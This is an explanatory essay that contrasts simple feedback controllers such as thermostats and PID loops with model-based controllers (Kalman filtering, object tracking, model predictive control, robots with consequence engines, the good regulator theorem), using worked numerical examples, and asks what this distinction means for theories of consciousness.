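# Simple control loops and controllers with a world model: where the line falls and why it matters for consciousness

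## What is a control loop, and what would it mean for one to have a world model?

In a control loop, a machine repeatedly measures something, computes an output from the measurement, and uses that output to drive an actuator, which is a device that acts on the surroundings, such as a heater, valve or motor. Room thermostats, cruise controls and the regulators in oil refineries all run such loops, today mostly on small processors.

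Most of these programs hold almost no information about their surroundings. Some controllers also have a world model, which is stored, continually updated information about things outside the controller, how they relate and how they change. The controller uses this information to act. A warehouse robot needs something like this to steer around a pallet its camera can no longer see, but an electric kettle does not. This is an engineering difference, but it also interests philosophers and biologists because several theories of consciousness place a boundary for consciousness near it, while others deny that there is one there.

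### One cycle of a thermostat

Take a room that loses 100 watts of heat for every degree by which it is warmer than the air outside, on a day when the air outside is at 0 °C. Someone wants the room at 20 °C. Engineers call the thing under control the plant, and the value that the controller tries to hold the setpoint. The plant here is the room. (The textbook chapter *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, which opens with a household furnace, counts the furnace as part of the plant as well.) A program for the job fits in ten lines:

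```
heater = OFF
repeat forever:
    wait_for_clock_tick()        # once a second
    setpoint = read_dial()       # 20.0
    temp = read_thermometer()
    if temp < setpoint - 0.5:
        heater = ON
    if temp > setpoint + 0.5:
        heater = OFF
    set_relay(heater)
```

Suppose the thermometer returns 19.4. The first test succeeds because 19.4 is below 19.5, so the program sets the heater to ON. The second test fails. The last line closes a relay, current flows through the heater, and the program waits for the next tick. A second later the reading is probably still 19.4, and the same steps repeat.

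Programmers call this arrangement a superloop, which the Rust Embedded documentation describes as a main control loop that does several things in sequence. *Patterns for Time-Triggered Embedded Systems* (Pont, 2001) gives a framework for a central heating system whose endless loop makes just three calls: get the required temperature, get the actual temperature, and control the boiler. The processor does one thing at a time, so a button pressed during a delay has no effect until the loop gets back to checking the button. Superloops can also be long. The one in the mbedded.ninja tutorial *how to write super loops in firmware* services a motion sensor, a motor and a serial port in turn. A long loop may be many short ones run in sequence, so the amount of code is a poor guide to whether a controller has a world model.

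The arrangement works because of feedback. The heater warms the room, the room warms the thermometer, and the next decision depends on the new reading. How much this buys is easiest to see in a case with numbers. *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* describes a simplified car in which one degree of throttle adds 10 mph and a 1% uphill grade costs 5 mph. A controller that sets the throttle from the desired speed alone, without looking at the speedometer, lets a car set to 65 mph drop to 60 on that hill. A controller that sets the throttle to ten times the difference between desired and measured speed loses about 0.05 mph to the same hill. It has no sensor for hills and no stored information about them. (The price is a small standing error, about 64.4 mph on the flat instead of 65. The same fault turns up in the heated room below, in a worse form.)

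The thermostat program does store one bit, which records whether the heater was on or off in the last cycle. At a reading of 20.0 neither test succeeds, so the heater stays on if the room has been warming up and off if it has been cooling down. The same reading can therefore lead to two different outputs, depending on the stored bit. Whatever a system carries over from one cycle to the next in this way is its state. Without the bit, the program would need a single threshold at 20, and the relay would chatter each time sensor noise pushed the reading across it.

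With a 3,000-watt heater, in a room that warms by one degree an hour for every 100 watts of surplus heat, the temperature takes about six minutes to rise from 19.5 to 20.5 °C and about three minutes to fall back. The heater is on two thirds of the time, so it delivers an average of 2,000 watts. This equals the room's heat loss at 20 °C, although the program doesn't contain that figure.

### Proportional and integral control

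On/off control keeps the temperature swinging. A smoother method is to make the heating power proportional to the error *e*, the setpoint minus the reading:

*u* = *k*ₚ *e*

Here *u* is the power in watts and *k*ₚ, the proportional gain, says how many watts to supply per degree of error. Let the gain be 500 watts per degree. When the room is at 16 °C the heater supplies 2,000 watts against a loss of 1,600, and the room warms. At 18 °C it supplies 1,000 watts against a loss of 1,800, and the room cools. The temperature *T* settles where the two flows match:

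500 × (20 − *T*) = 100 × *T*, which gives *T* = 16.7 °C

So the room stays more than three degrees too cold for as long as the system runs, even though every part works correctly. At 20 °C the error would be zero, so the heater would supply no heat and the room could not stay at that temperature.

Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, give the general result. With proportional control the error that remains, as a fraction of the setpoint, is

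1 / (1 + *k*ₚ*P*(0))

where *P*(0) is the change in the plant's output, once everything has settled, per unit of steady input. For the room *P*(0) is 0.01 degrees per watt, the product is 5, and the leftover error is one sixth of 20 degrees. A higher gain helps: at 2,000 watts per degree the room would settle at 19.0 °C. But it helps only up to a point, because in plants that respond with several lags a high gain produces oscillation. In an example that Åström and Murray work through, a gain of 5 leaves an error of 17% and a gain of 8 makes the system unstable.

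One remedy is to add a constant 2,000 watts to the output. Early controllers had a setting for this, the reset value, which an operator adjusted by hand. The trouble is that the right constant depends on exactly how leaky the room is, and usually nobody has that number. The better remedy is to let the controller arrive at the constant by itself, by adding up the error over time. This is proportional-integral control, or PI:

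*u*(*t*) = *k*ₚ *e*(*t*) + *k*ᵢ ∫₀ᵗ *e*(*τ*) d*τ*

The first term responds to the present error. The second is the running total of all the error since the controller started, multiplied by an integral gain *k*ᵢ. A program stores this total, the integral, as one number. Each cycle, it adds to the number if the room is too cold and subtracts from it if the room is too warm.

Suppose the room has settled at 16.7 °C under proportional control and someone now switches on an integral term with a gain of 500 watts per degree per hour. The temperature and the two parts of the output then develop like this:

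| Hours | Room | Proportional part | Integral part | Total heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.7 °C | 1,667 W | 0 W | 1,667 W |
| 1 | 18.5 °C | 764 W | 1,234 W | 1,998 W |
| 2 | 19.4 °C | 282 W | 1,718 W | 2,000 W |
| 4 | 19.9 °C | 38 W | 1,962 W | 2,000 W |
| 6 | 20.0 °C | 5 W | 1,995 W | 2,000 W |

The controller's output shifts from the proportional term to the integral term. When the error reaches zero, the proportional term supplies nothing and the integral term supplies 2,000 watts, a value an operator would otherwise have had to find and set.

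Åström and Murray give a short argument that the error must vanish in any plant that settles, linear or not. Once the system has settled, the controller's output and the error are both constant. If the error were not zero, the running total would keep growing or shrinking and the output would change with it, which contradicts the assumption that the system has settled. The argument assumes that the system can settle, but a real heater has a maximum power. Starting from 0 °C, the proportional part alone would call for 10,000 watts, and the total would keep growing while the heater ran at full power. Practical programs therefore include a correction that restrains the total whenever the actuator is at its limit.

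Engineers often add a third term, proportional to how fast the error is changing, which turns PI into PID control. The program is still tiny. Åström and Murray's full version stores three numbers from one cycle to the next, and between reading the sensor and setting the output it does four multiplications and four additions and checks the actuator's limits. Most of the world's regulatory controllers are PI or PID. Åström and Murray cite a survey of more than eleven thousand regulatory controllers in refining, chemicals and paper, of which 97% used PID feedback, and another of boiler-turbine units in Guangdong, where 94.4% of the controllers were plain PI and only 1.9% were more advanced than PID.

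### What a model would add

According to Åström and Murray, a PI controller does not predict the plant's future, and a PID controller predicts it only by extending the recent trend in a straight line. More advanced designs use a mathematical model of the plant to predict its future state, and some also use the model to calculate quantities that no sensor measures.

A program with a model of the heated room would store the room's heat loss per degree, the rate at which surplus heat warms the room, and the outside temperature. Before switching the relay, it could calculate that half an hour without heating would cool the room from 20 °C to about 12 °C, and use that prediction to choose its action. The PI program lacks the information for this calculation, so it can only act and wait for the next reading.

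The loop also depends on where its sensor is. *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* describes one author's kitchen renovation, which put the new ovens against a wall with the thermostat on its other side. When dinner is in the oven on a cold day, the thermostat warms up, the heating stays off, and the study gets very cold. The loop is working perfectly, since it holds its sensor at the setpoint, but nothing in it corresponds to an oven, a wall or a study. A controller with a suitable model of the house could attribute a sudden rise at one sensor at dinner time to the oven and keep heating.

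A model-based controller, as defined here, uses a model of the plant or its surroundings while it runs. A model used only during design does not count. Åström and Murray, for example, use equations for a car on a slope to choose the gains of a cruise control, but the controller in the car is a PI loop with two gains (0.74 and 0.19 in one version of the example) and does not contain those equations. A reactive controller's output depends on current readings and at most a few stored values, with no internal representation of things in the world. One could reasonably ask whether the 2,000 watts in the integral term is already a very small model of the room, a question control theorists have discussed at length.

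In *The Nature of Explanation*, the psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943) suggested that an organism which carries a "small-scale model" of outside reality and of its own possible actions can try out alternatives, pick the best one, and react to situations before they arise. He used "model" to mean any physical or chemical system with a "similar relation-structure" to the process it imitates, so that it works in the same way in the respects that matter at the moment. A model need not look like what it imitates. His example was Kelvin's tide predictor, which uses pulleys and levers to add together oscillations of different frequencies, so that its output rises and falls as the water will at a given port.

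Craik split the use of a model into three steps, which he thought were the same in a calculating machine and a person. First, external events are translated into symbols, which may be words, gear positions or patterns of nerve activity. These symbols then interact to produce further symbols. Finally, the result is translated back into external events, as when a builder follows a design, or at least checked against what happens. An engineer who works out that a bridge will bear a train has gone through all three steps without building the bridge. The thermostat lacks a middle step that could run ahead of events. Its program produces an output by comparison from the current reading, without first testing a possible action on a model.

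### Reflex agents and model-based agents

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's artificial intelligence textbook draws a similar distinction for programs in general. In its chapter *Intelligent Agents*, an agent program takes a percept, the current input from its sensors, and returns an action. A simple reflex agent chooses its action from the current percept alone. It follows rules of the form "if the car in front is braking, start braking", and may need only a few logic gates.

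Such an agent works only if its current percept contains everything the decision requires. Russell and Norvig give the example of a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, A on the left and B on the right. The cleaner has a dirt sensor but no location sensor, so it perceives only "dirty" or "clean". If the square is dirty, it should clean it. If the square is clean, it should move to the other one, but no fixed direction works from both squares. A cleaner that always moves left will push against the wall forever if it starts in A, and one that always moves right will do the same in B. A cleaner that chooses its direction at random reaches the other square in two steps on average.

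Their general solution is for the agent "to keep track of the part of the world it can't see now". A model-based reflex agent stores a description of the current situation and revises it in every cycle, using the old description, its own last action, the new percept and a model. The model covers how the world changes by itself (an overtaking car will generally be closer than it was a moment ago) and what the agent's own actions do (turning the wheel clockwise takes the car to the right). After the update, the agent applies its rules just as a simple reflex agent does. The stored description is a best guess. For example, an automated taxi stuck behind a large truck may have to act without sensing what is holding up the traffic.

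Russell and Norvig require very little of a model. They count knowledge of how the world works as a model whether it takes the form of simple Boolean circuits or complete scientific theories. For the braking rule, they say, the agent may need to store only the previous camera frame, so that it can detect when two red lights at the edges of the vehicle ahead come on together.

The vacuum cleaner shows that having a world model depends little on how much memory a controller has. If the cleaner stores one bit for its location, with the rule that moving right puts it in B and moving left puts it in A, the bit is correct after the first move, whichever square it started in. The cleaner can then shuttle between the squares without a location sensor or a coin flip. The thermostat also stores one bit, but that bit is a copy of its own last command, kept so that the relay does not chatter. The cleaner's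 bit stands in for a fact about the surroundings that no sensor detects, and a rule about the effects of movement keeps it up to date. This is roughly the difference between state and a world model, at the smallest possible scale. The difference is not clean, because someone could insist that the thermostat's bit is also about something, namely whether the heater is on. Answering that objection requires a theory of what makes a stored value be about anything.

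### Why consciousness comes into it

A system is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be that system. There is something it is like for a person to taste coffee or stub a toe, but most people assume there is nothing it is like to be a thermostat. Phenomenal consciousness is different from intelligence or skill, so knowing that a machine drives a car very well would not settle whether it is conscious in this sense.

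World models become relevant if consciousness depends more on how a system is organised than on what it is made of. Craik leaned towards this view. His hypothesis would attribute consciousness to matter "when it is physically organised in certain ways", though he called this a remote speculation. Anyone who adopts the hypothesis has to say which ways. Sensing, acting and feedback seem insufficient, since the thermostat has all three. A model of the surroundings is an obvious next candidate, because human experience seems to present a world of objects that stay where they are when one looks away. That is much closer to what a model-based controller stores than to a series of thermometer readings. A model is also easier to look for than experience. An engineer can search a program for a stored record of things outside it, while nobody knows how to look for experience directly. But brains differ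 from thermostats in many other ways, including being alive, and it would take an argument to show that having a model is the difference that matters. Kelvin's tide predictor contains a model of the tides by Craik's own definition, and hardly anyone thinks it has experiences.

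## What does a model-based controller do that a simple loop does not?

Kelvin's tide predictor calculates the height of the water without ever measuring it. If someone sets one of its wheels wrongly, the output drifts from the real tide and nothing in the machine corrects it. A controller that acts on a model needs the model to keep matching events, so its cycle has more steps than the thermostat's. The controller predicts what its sensors should report, compares the prediction with the reading, corrects its stored estimate, chooses an action, and repeats.

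Engineers usually divide this work between two pieces of software. A state estimator combines predictions with noisy readings to infer quantities that no sensor measures directly. A planner then uses the estimate to choose an action.

### A person behind a pillar

Suppose a robot is following a person along a corridor. Its program stores estimates of the person's speed and distance from the corridor's entrance. At 4.0 m, the person, walking at 0.5 m/s, disappears behind a pillar, and no sensor detects them for the next two seconds.

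The program carries on with the estimate it has. In each cycle it adds the distance that the person should have covered:

new position = old position + speed × elapsed time

After two seconds this gives 4.0 + 0.5 × 2 = 5.0 m. The program also stores how wrong the estimate is likely to be, in the form of a variance, which is the expected value of the squared error. A variance of 0.08 means a typical error of about 0.28 m, because 0.28² is roughly 0.08. While the person is out of sight the variance grows, since a small error in the speed becomes a larger error in the position with every second that passes. If position and speed both start with a variance of 0.08, and their errors are unrelated, the variance of the position after *t* seconds is 0.08 + 0.08*t*²:

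| Seconds without a reading | Predicted position | Variance | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 m | 0.08 | 0.28 m |
| 0.5 | 4.25 m | 0.10 | 0.32 m |
| 1 | 4.50 m | 0.16 | 0.40 m |
| 1.5 | 4.75 m | 0.26 | 0.51 m |
| 2 | 5.00 m | 0.40 | 0.63 m |

Now the person comes out from behind the pillar, and a laser scanner puts them at 5.3 m. The scanner makes errors too, with a variance of 0.10. The prediction and the reading disagree by 0.3 m, and the program has to settle on one figure. The Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960, does this in three short calculations. It begins with the gain, *K*, the fraction of the disagreement by which the estimate will move:

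*K* = 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.10) = 0.8

The new estimate is the prediction plus that fraction of the disagreement:

5.0 + 0.8 × (5.3 − 5.0) = 5.24 m

And the new variance is what remains of the old one:

(1 − 0.8) × 0.40 = 0.08

The estimate ends up near the reading because the reading was more accurate than the prediction. With a poor scanner, whose errors had a variance of 1.60, the gain would be 0.2 and the estimate would move only to 5.06 m. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) derives the same rule for two sensors that measure one quantity. The best estimate is an average that gives more weight to the less noisy source, and its variance is always smaller than that of either source alone. Here the estimate's variance is 0.08, below the scanner's 0.10, so combining the fresh reading with even a prediction two seconds out of date gives a better estimate than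 the reading alone.

The filter also corrects the speed, although the scanner measures only positions. A person who is further along than predicted has probably been walking faster than predicted. With the numbers above, the stored speed rises from 0.5 to about 0.6 m/s.

*State Estimation* (2026) explains that the original filter assumes linear equations for how the state changes and how readings depend on it, and errors that follow a bell curve. Engineers get round the first assumption with an extended version of the filter, which replaces curved relationships with straight-line approximations. The bell curve assumption is more awkward. If a side corridor opens behind the pillar, the person is either near 5 m in the main corridor or somewhere down the side one, and a single bell curve cannot represent both possibilities.

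Suppose a purely reactive robot is following the person during the same two seconds. Its rule is to drive towards any person it detects, faster if they are further away, and to stop if it detects nobody. It stops as soon as the person disappears behind the pillar, because its input is then the same as in an empty corridor. When the person comes out, it starts again with up to 1.3 m of extra distance to make up. A robot that uses only a distance sensor does worse, because the sensor now measures the distance to the pillar, so the robot follows the pillar instead of the person.

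A designer could improve the reactive robot with a single stored value, its last motor command, which it would repeat for two seconds after losing the person. In a straight, empty corridor, it would then behave much like the robot with the filter. But if the pillar is in the robot's own path, repeating the last command would make it crash. The robot with the filter estimates that the person is now at 5.0 m, so it still has somewhere to steer towards, whatever route it has to take.

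*Human-Aware Target Tracking and Navigation* (Gupta, Gideon and colleagues, 2026) describes a real robot that follows a person in this way. For each person, its program stores a position (two coordinates), a heading and a speed, and updates them with an extended Kalman filter. The laser scanner measures only position, and the filter infers heading and speed from how the position changes. The program gives the scanner's readings a variance of 0.1, as in the example. In every cycle it also adds some variance to the prediction, more for heading and speed than for position, because people can stop or turn abruptly. When the scanner loses the person, the program skips the correction and keeps predicting from the last known speed.

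### Keeping several things apart

One estimate is enough in an empty corridor. In a crowded one, the program needs a separate record for each person and some way of deciding which reading belongs to which record. Such a record is an object track: it holds the estimated position and motion of one particular thing and lasts from reading to reading. The whole cycle looks roughly like this:

```
repeat forever:
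    wait_for_clock_tick()
    for each track:
        predict(track)             # move it on, raise its variance
    readings = read_sensors()
    pairs = match(readings, tracks)
    for each (reading, track) in pairs:
        correct(track, reading)    # the Kalman step
    for each reading that matches no track:
        create_track(reading)
    for each track with no reading for 5 seconds:
        delete_track(track)
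    action = choose_action(tracks, map)
    drive_motors(action)
```

The hard part is matching readings to tracks. Suppose two people come out from behind the pillar, and the scanner reports one at 5.3 m and the other at 7.5 m. The program has one track, with a predicted position of 5.0 m. The variances of the prediction and the reading add up to 0.50, so they typically disagree by about 0.71 m. The 5.3 m reading differs from the prediction by less than half that amount, and the 7.5 m reading by three and a half times that amount. Programs usually set a limit, called a gate, beyond which they don't match a reading to a track. With a gate at three times the typical disagreement, the program would use the 5.3 m reading to correct the existing track and create a new track at 7.5 m.

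If both readings fall inside the gate, the program needs another rule, and Gammelli and colleagues list the usual ones. Global nearest neighbour picks the set of pairs with the smallest total disagreement. Joint probabilistic data association corrects each track with a blend of the possible readings, weighted by how probable each match is. Multiple hypothesis tracking keeps several sets of pairs in memory until later readings rule some of them out. Any of these methods can swap two people's tracks when they pass close to each other. The camera software on Gupta and colleagues' robot gives each person a number and uses both appearance and predicted position to keep the number with the right person, although this too can fail in a crowd where people look alike.

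Creating and deleting tracks requires more rules of this kind. On the same robot, the program projects the camera's view of a person onto the floor and looks for laser points within half a metre of that point. If a prediction drifts more than a metre from where the camera places the person, the program resets the track to the camera's position and raises its variance. After five seconds without a laser reading, it deletes the track to save memory, even if the person is still there. The filter then holds no information about them, and the program may track them as a new person if they reappear. In one trial, the robot turned a corner and found its target again, but the camera software gave the person a different number.

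Besides tracks of moving things, a controller can keep a map of things that mostly stay put. A robot in a new building often has to build its map while working out where it is on the map, a task called simultaneous localisation and mapping. In a small exercise set by Gammelli and colleagues, a robot drives among four landmarks whose positions it has to discover. The program stores three numbers for the robot (two coordinates and a heading) and two for each landmark, and estimates all eleven with one extended Kalman filter. The filter also stores how the errors in these numbers are correlated, so a good reading of one landmark can improve the estimate of another that is out of range.

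The person-following robot uses a ready-made map of junctions and corners, joined by links that show where people can walk. Gupta and colleagues added the map because predictions that assume constant speed soon become absurd indoors, such as a person walking through a wall. When the program loses a track, it moves the person's estimated position along the links, keeping to the left as people do in that building, and follows each branch at a junction. It may ignore the branch straight ahead if the robot has a clear view of it, since a person who had gone that way would still be visible. The program is then using the lack of a reading as evidence of where the person is, which requires both a track and a map.

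In five trials totalling 20 minutes, with up to ten other people around, the robot lost its target seven times, for between one and seven seconds each time. It found the person again in five of the seven cases, too small a sample to avoid leaving the true recovery rate very uncertain. Another robot, in *RPF-Search* (2025), actively looks for a hidden person. If somebody blocks its view, it overtakes them, or in a narrow corridor follows them until there is room to pass.

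The four numbers in a track do not include relations such as "behind" and "approaching", but a program can calculate them when needed. A person is approaching if their predicted distance from the robot is shrinking, and they are behind the pillar if a straight line from the robot to their estimated position crosses the pillar's outline on the map. The program does not have to update these relations separately, because they change with the coordinates.

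A program can also store a relation as a separate entry, for example "person 55 is behind pillar 3". This takes more work, since the entry may become false as soon as the robot moves. But stored relations can record facts that coordinates don't contain, such as the links between places on the map and the tag that marks which person to follow. A stored "behind" could also change how the program treats missing readings. The program should keep a track behind a pillar for a while without readings, but a track in plain view that gets none is probably a mistake.

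### Trying out actions on a model

A controller that tracks the state of the world still needs a way to choose its actions. Russell and Norvig's model-based reflex agent applies fixed rules to its updated description of the world. Model predictive control uses the model to predict the results of possible actions before taking one.

The heated room from the previous section can show how, with the same 3,000-watt heater and the air outside still at 0 °C. Suppose the occupants want 15 °C at night and 20 °C from 7:00. At 6:00 the room is at 15 °C. The program can set the heater to off, half power or full power for each half-hour, and it looks one hour ahead, which leaves nine possible sequences. For each one it calculates the temperature at 6:30 and at 7:00. The score is the sum of the squared differences from the temperatures that the occupants want, so a low score is good. Here are the best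 five:

| 6:00 to 6:30 | 6:30 to 7:00 | Room at 6:30 | Room at 7:00 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| half | full | 15.0 °C | 20.9 °C | 0.8 |
| half | half | 15.0 °C | 15.0 °C | 25.0 |
| full | half | 20.9 °C | 18.6 °C | 36.8 |
| off | full | 9.1 °C | 17.3 °C | 42.0 |
| full | full | 20.9 °C | 24.5 °C | 54.9 |

The program sets the heater to half power and discards the rest of the plan. At 6:30 it reads the thermometer and repeats the calculation, looking ahead to 7:30. If someone has opened a window and the room is at 14 °C instead of the predicted 15, the new simulations start from 14. The best sequence is then full power followed by half power, so the program sets the heater to full. A thermostat on a timer would not turn the heater on until 7:00, when the setpoint changes and an error first appears, and the room would then take about another 24 minutes to reach 20 °C.

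Gammelli and colleagues write the problem in general form. The controller looks for the actions *u*₀, *u*₁, …, *u*ₙ₋₁ that minimise

*h*(*x*ₙ) + Σ *g*(*x*ₖ, *u*ₖ), summed from *k* = 0 to *n* − 1,

where the model supplies each predicted state from the one before:

*x*ₖ₊₁ = *Ax*ₖ + *Bu*ₖ

*x*ₖ is the state after *k* steps, *n* is the number of steps in the horizon, *g* scores each step and *h* scores the final state. *A* describes how the plant changes by itself, and *B* describes how the actions change it. The designer can also forbid certain states and actions, such as a temperature above a safety limit. There are usually too many action sequences to list, so a real controller uses numerical optimisation to find a good one. Engineers can also solve the problem in advance and store the answers in a table, so that the program doesn't simulate anything while it runs.

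The controller discards most of every plan so that it can make a new one using the latest measurements. Otherwise it would keep following an hour-old plan even after someone opened a window. The method took hold in the 1970s in chemical plants, where processes were slow enough for the computers of the time. Robots now repeat the calculation tens or hundreds of times a second.

A model-based controller can still fail if its horizon is too short. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a car driving fast towards an obstacle. If the controller looks only a short way ahead, the obstacle may enter its calculations only when the car can no longer stop in time. Designers guard against this by choosing *h* to penalise bad final states, or by requiring every plan to end in a state from which the controller can keep the plant safe.

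A machine with a world model usually also contains several simple control loops, which work beneath the model-based controller. The person-following robot compares possible velocities, rejects those that would lead to a collision and picks one of the rest. A PI-type controller then turns the chosen velocity into wheel motion. A drone of the kind Gammelli and colleagues describe might update its map twice a second and its planned path ten times a second, while its flight controller runs 200 times a second.

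### Robots that simulate themselves and their neighbours

The model of the room contains a single temperature, but some robots carry a whole simulator, of the kind engineers use to test a robot before they build it. Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the University of the West of England, has worked on such robots, and *Robots with Internal Models* (Winfield, 2014) describes the design. The simulator contains models of the surroundings and of the robot's body, including its sensors and motors, along with a copy of the robot's control program. Tracking software sets the simulated world to match the current situation. The simulator then runs each possible next action in turn, and another program checks the results.

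In one of Winfield's examples, a robot has a wall to its left and a hole straight ahead. It can go left, go straight on, go right or stand still. In the simulator, going left ends in a collision with the wall and going straight on ends at the bottom of the hole, so the checking program rules out both. The robot's ordinary controller then chooses between the other two, and goes right because that brings it closer to its destination. Winfield calls the added machinery a consequence engine. His blog post about the first working version, *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures* (Robohub, 2014), explains that the engine only vetoes actions and never steers the robot. According to *Experiments in artificial culture*, a typical engine simulates 30 actions for 10 seconds each and starts again every half-second, so the simulator has to run 600 times faster than real time.

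Christian Blum, Winfield and Verena Hafner tested the idea in *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots* (2018). They put six small wheeled robots in a corridor 2.2 m long and 1 m wide. Five started at random positions, drove straight ahead and turned away from anything their infrared sensors detected within a few centimetres. The sixth had to travel from one end to the other at up to 10 cm per second while keeping other robots at least 22 cm away. It used a consequence engine in half the runs and a purely reactive controller in the other half, which drove straight for the goal and avoided obstacles by infrared. Each pair of runs used the same random starting arrangement for both controllers, with 54 pairs on real robots and 88 in simulation.

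| | Reactive controller | Consequence engine |
|---|---|---|
| Time with another robot too close (real robots) | 25.2% | 2.0% |
| Time with another robot too close (simulated robots) | 22.3% | 0.35% |
| Time to reach the end (real robots) | 19.6 s | 31.6 s |
| Distance travelled (real robots) | 1.93 m | 2.65 m |

The robot with the engine was much safer but a good deal slower. Winfield's *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* (2018) and Robohub's *Simulation-based internal models for safer robots* (2018) both report that the danger fell to zero. That is nearly right for the simulated robots, but the real ones still spent 2% of the time too close to another robot.

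Some of the engine's advantage may also come from better sensing rather than simulation. The reactive robot's sensors reached only a few centimetres, so it could not respond to another robot 20 cm away. The robot with the engine received the other robots' positions from a motion-capture system, a set of cameras that track reflective markers. A fairer comparison would have included a reactive robot that received the same positions and turned away from anything within, say, 30 cm. The engine also simulated the other robots using the same control program that they actually ran, which would not be possible for people in a corridor. Blum, Winfield and Hafner list the outside tracking and the ready-made models among the limits of their work.

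A smaller experiment shows what happens when a robot's model of its neighbours is wrong. Winfield describes two robots approaching each other head-on, each with an engine that predicts the other will go straight on unless something blocks it. In four of five runs the robots passed without trouble. In the fifth, both turned into each other's way at the same moment and did a brief "dance", as people do on pavements, before getting past.

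Winfield contrasts his simulations with the internal models of classical control. A classical model is usually a set of equations for the plant, the system being controlled, and represents the surroundings only as certain disturbances. Winfield's simulator models the robot and its surroundings, including anything else that moves. The difference matters more for robots than for heating, because a robot's plant is its own body, and a model of that alone leaves out the world. A four-legged robot that Josh Bongard and colleagues built in 2006 came close to this. It learned a model of its own body, and relearned it after damage, but had no model of its surroundings. A heating controller's plant is the room, so a plant model already describes something outside the controller.

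The boundary between the two kinds of model is not sharp. Blum, Winfield and Hafner point out that most classical models predict only a short way ahead, but a program can chain many short predictions into a long one. Owen Holland and Rod Goodman, whose work Winfield cites, earlier connected robots of this kind with machine consciousness.

### Six separate features

"Having a model" thus covers several different features, and a controller can have some of them without the others. Anyone who says that consciousness requires a world model has to say which of these are necessary:

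1. State that persists. The program carries something over from one cycle to the next.
2. State about something not now sensed. A stored value concerns a thing that no sensor currently detects, such as the person behind the pillar.
3. Prediction without input. The program can calculate a later state from an earlier one with no new reading in between.
4. Separate objects and relations. The program has a record for each of several things, and stores or can calculate how they stand to one another.
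5. Comparison of alternative actions. The program works out the results of at least two possible actions before taking one.
6. A model of the system itself. Some of the stored information describes the machine's own body, position or control program.

A few of these depend on each other. For example, a value that represents something out of sight has to persist, and comparing actions requires some prediction of their results. Otherwise they occur in many combinations, in both commercial products and laboratories. The table also includes a very simple device, a car-park barrier that counts cars in and out and stays shut when the car park is full.

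| Controller | Persists | Not now sensed | Predicts | Objects and relations | Compares actions | Models itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | yes | disputed | no | no | no | no |
| Car-park barrier | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Kalman filter on one person | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Predictive heating controller | no | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Person-following robot with a map | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
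| Corridor robot with a consequence engine | barely | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The barrier keeps a count of cars that its sensor can no longer detect, but it predicts nothing. The predictive heating controller has hardly any memory. Its model consists of fixed numbers, and every half-hour it measures the temperature again and discards its old plan.

The corridor robot has the most detailed simulation of these examples but very little memory. Its engine throws away each set of results after half a second and keeps little more than a setting for how far ahead to simulate each action. The motion-capture system supplies new positions each time. If the cameras lost sight of another robot, the engine would have no record of its own from which to work out where that robot had gone. The Kalman filter in the pillar example keeps such a record, but it does not compare possible actions.

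## Does a controller need a model to do its job well?

The person-following robot needs its tracks and its map because people go out of sight, while a thermostat holds a room near 20 °C with neither. In 1970 Conant and Ashby, two researchers in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals, published *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. Their theorem proves much less than the title, which implies that even the thermostat must be a model of its room, although later work has found conditions under which something like the title is true. They also concluded that a brain must form models of its surroundings so far as it succeeds as a regulator. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, lists psychologists, neuroscientists and roboticists who have cited the theorem or a later relative of it, including Michael Graziano and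 Anil Seth, who both write about consciousness.

### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby start with a system, disturbances that affect it, a regulator, and an outcome that depends on what the system and the regulator do. Their example is a hunter shooting at a pheasant. The disturbances include the bird's angle of approach, the wind and the light. The system is the bird and the gun, and the regulator is in the hunter's brain. The outcome is good if the shot hits the bird.

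One would expect a good regulator to be one that produces good outcomes. For the proof, however, Conant and Ashby measure success by how little the outcome varies, whatever it is. Their measure is entropy:

*H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log₂ *p*(*z*)

Here *p*(*z*) is the probability of the outcome *z*, and the sum runs over all possible outcomes. The entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same, and it grows as the outcome becomes harder to predict. An optimal regulator makes the entropy as small as possible.

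A room with two identical heaters, A and B, is enough to follow the argument. The room loses 100 watts per degree, as before, and each heater supplies 1,000 watts, so each heater raises the room 10 degrees above the air outside. That air is at 20, 10 or 0 °C, each on a third of days. The room then settles at these temperatures:

| Outside | No heater | A only | B only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
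| 20 °C | 20 °C | 30 °C | 30 °C | 40 °C |
| 10 °C | 10 °C | 20 °C | 20 °C | 30 °C |
| 0 °C | 0 °C | 10 °C | 10 °C | 20 °C |

A regulator that runs heater A every day gets 30, 20 and 10 °C equally often, which is an entropy of 1.58 bits. A regulator that runs no heater on the warm days, A on the cool days and both on the freezing days always gets 20 °C, so its entropy is zero. (With bigger heaters, a regulator that kept the room at a steady 35 °C would also score zero, because entropy takes no account of whether anyone likes the outcome.)

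The main step of the proof is that an optimal regulator never produces two different outcomes from the same state of the system. If a regulator sometimes produced one outcome and sometimes another on cool days, it could shift slightly towards the outcome that is more common overall. That would make the two probabilities more unequal, which always lowers the entropy. Moving from 60/40 to 70/30, for example, lowers it from 0.97 to 0.88 bits. So the original regulator was not optimal.

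An optimal regulator can still vary its actions, as long as they lead to the same outcome. On cool days, it could choose randomly between heaters A and B. Conant and Ashby remove this variety by picking one of the equivalent actions and always using it. This leaves a fixed rule, *h*, that assigns one action to each state of the system: no heater for 20 °C, A for 10 °C, both for 0 °C. They call a regulator that follows such a rule a model of the system, because the rule maps the system's states to the regulator's actions. The mapping is a homomorphism, so it can lose information by assigning the same action to many different states.

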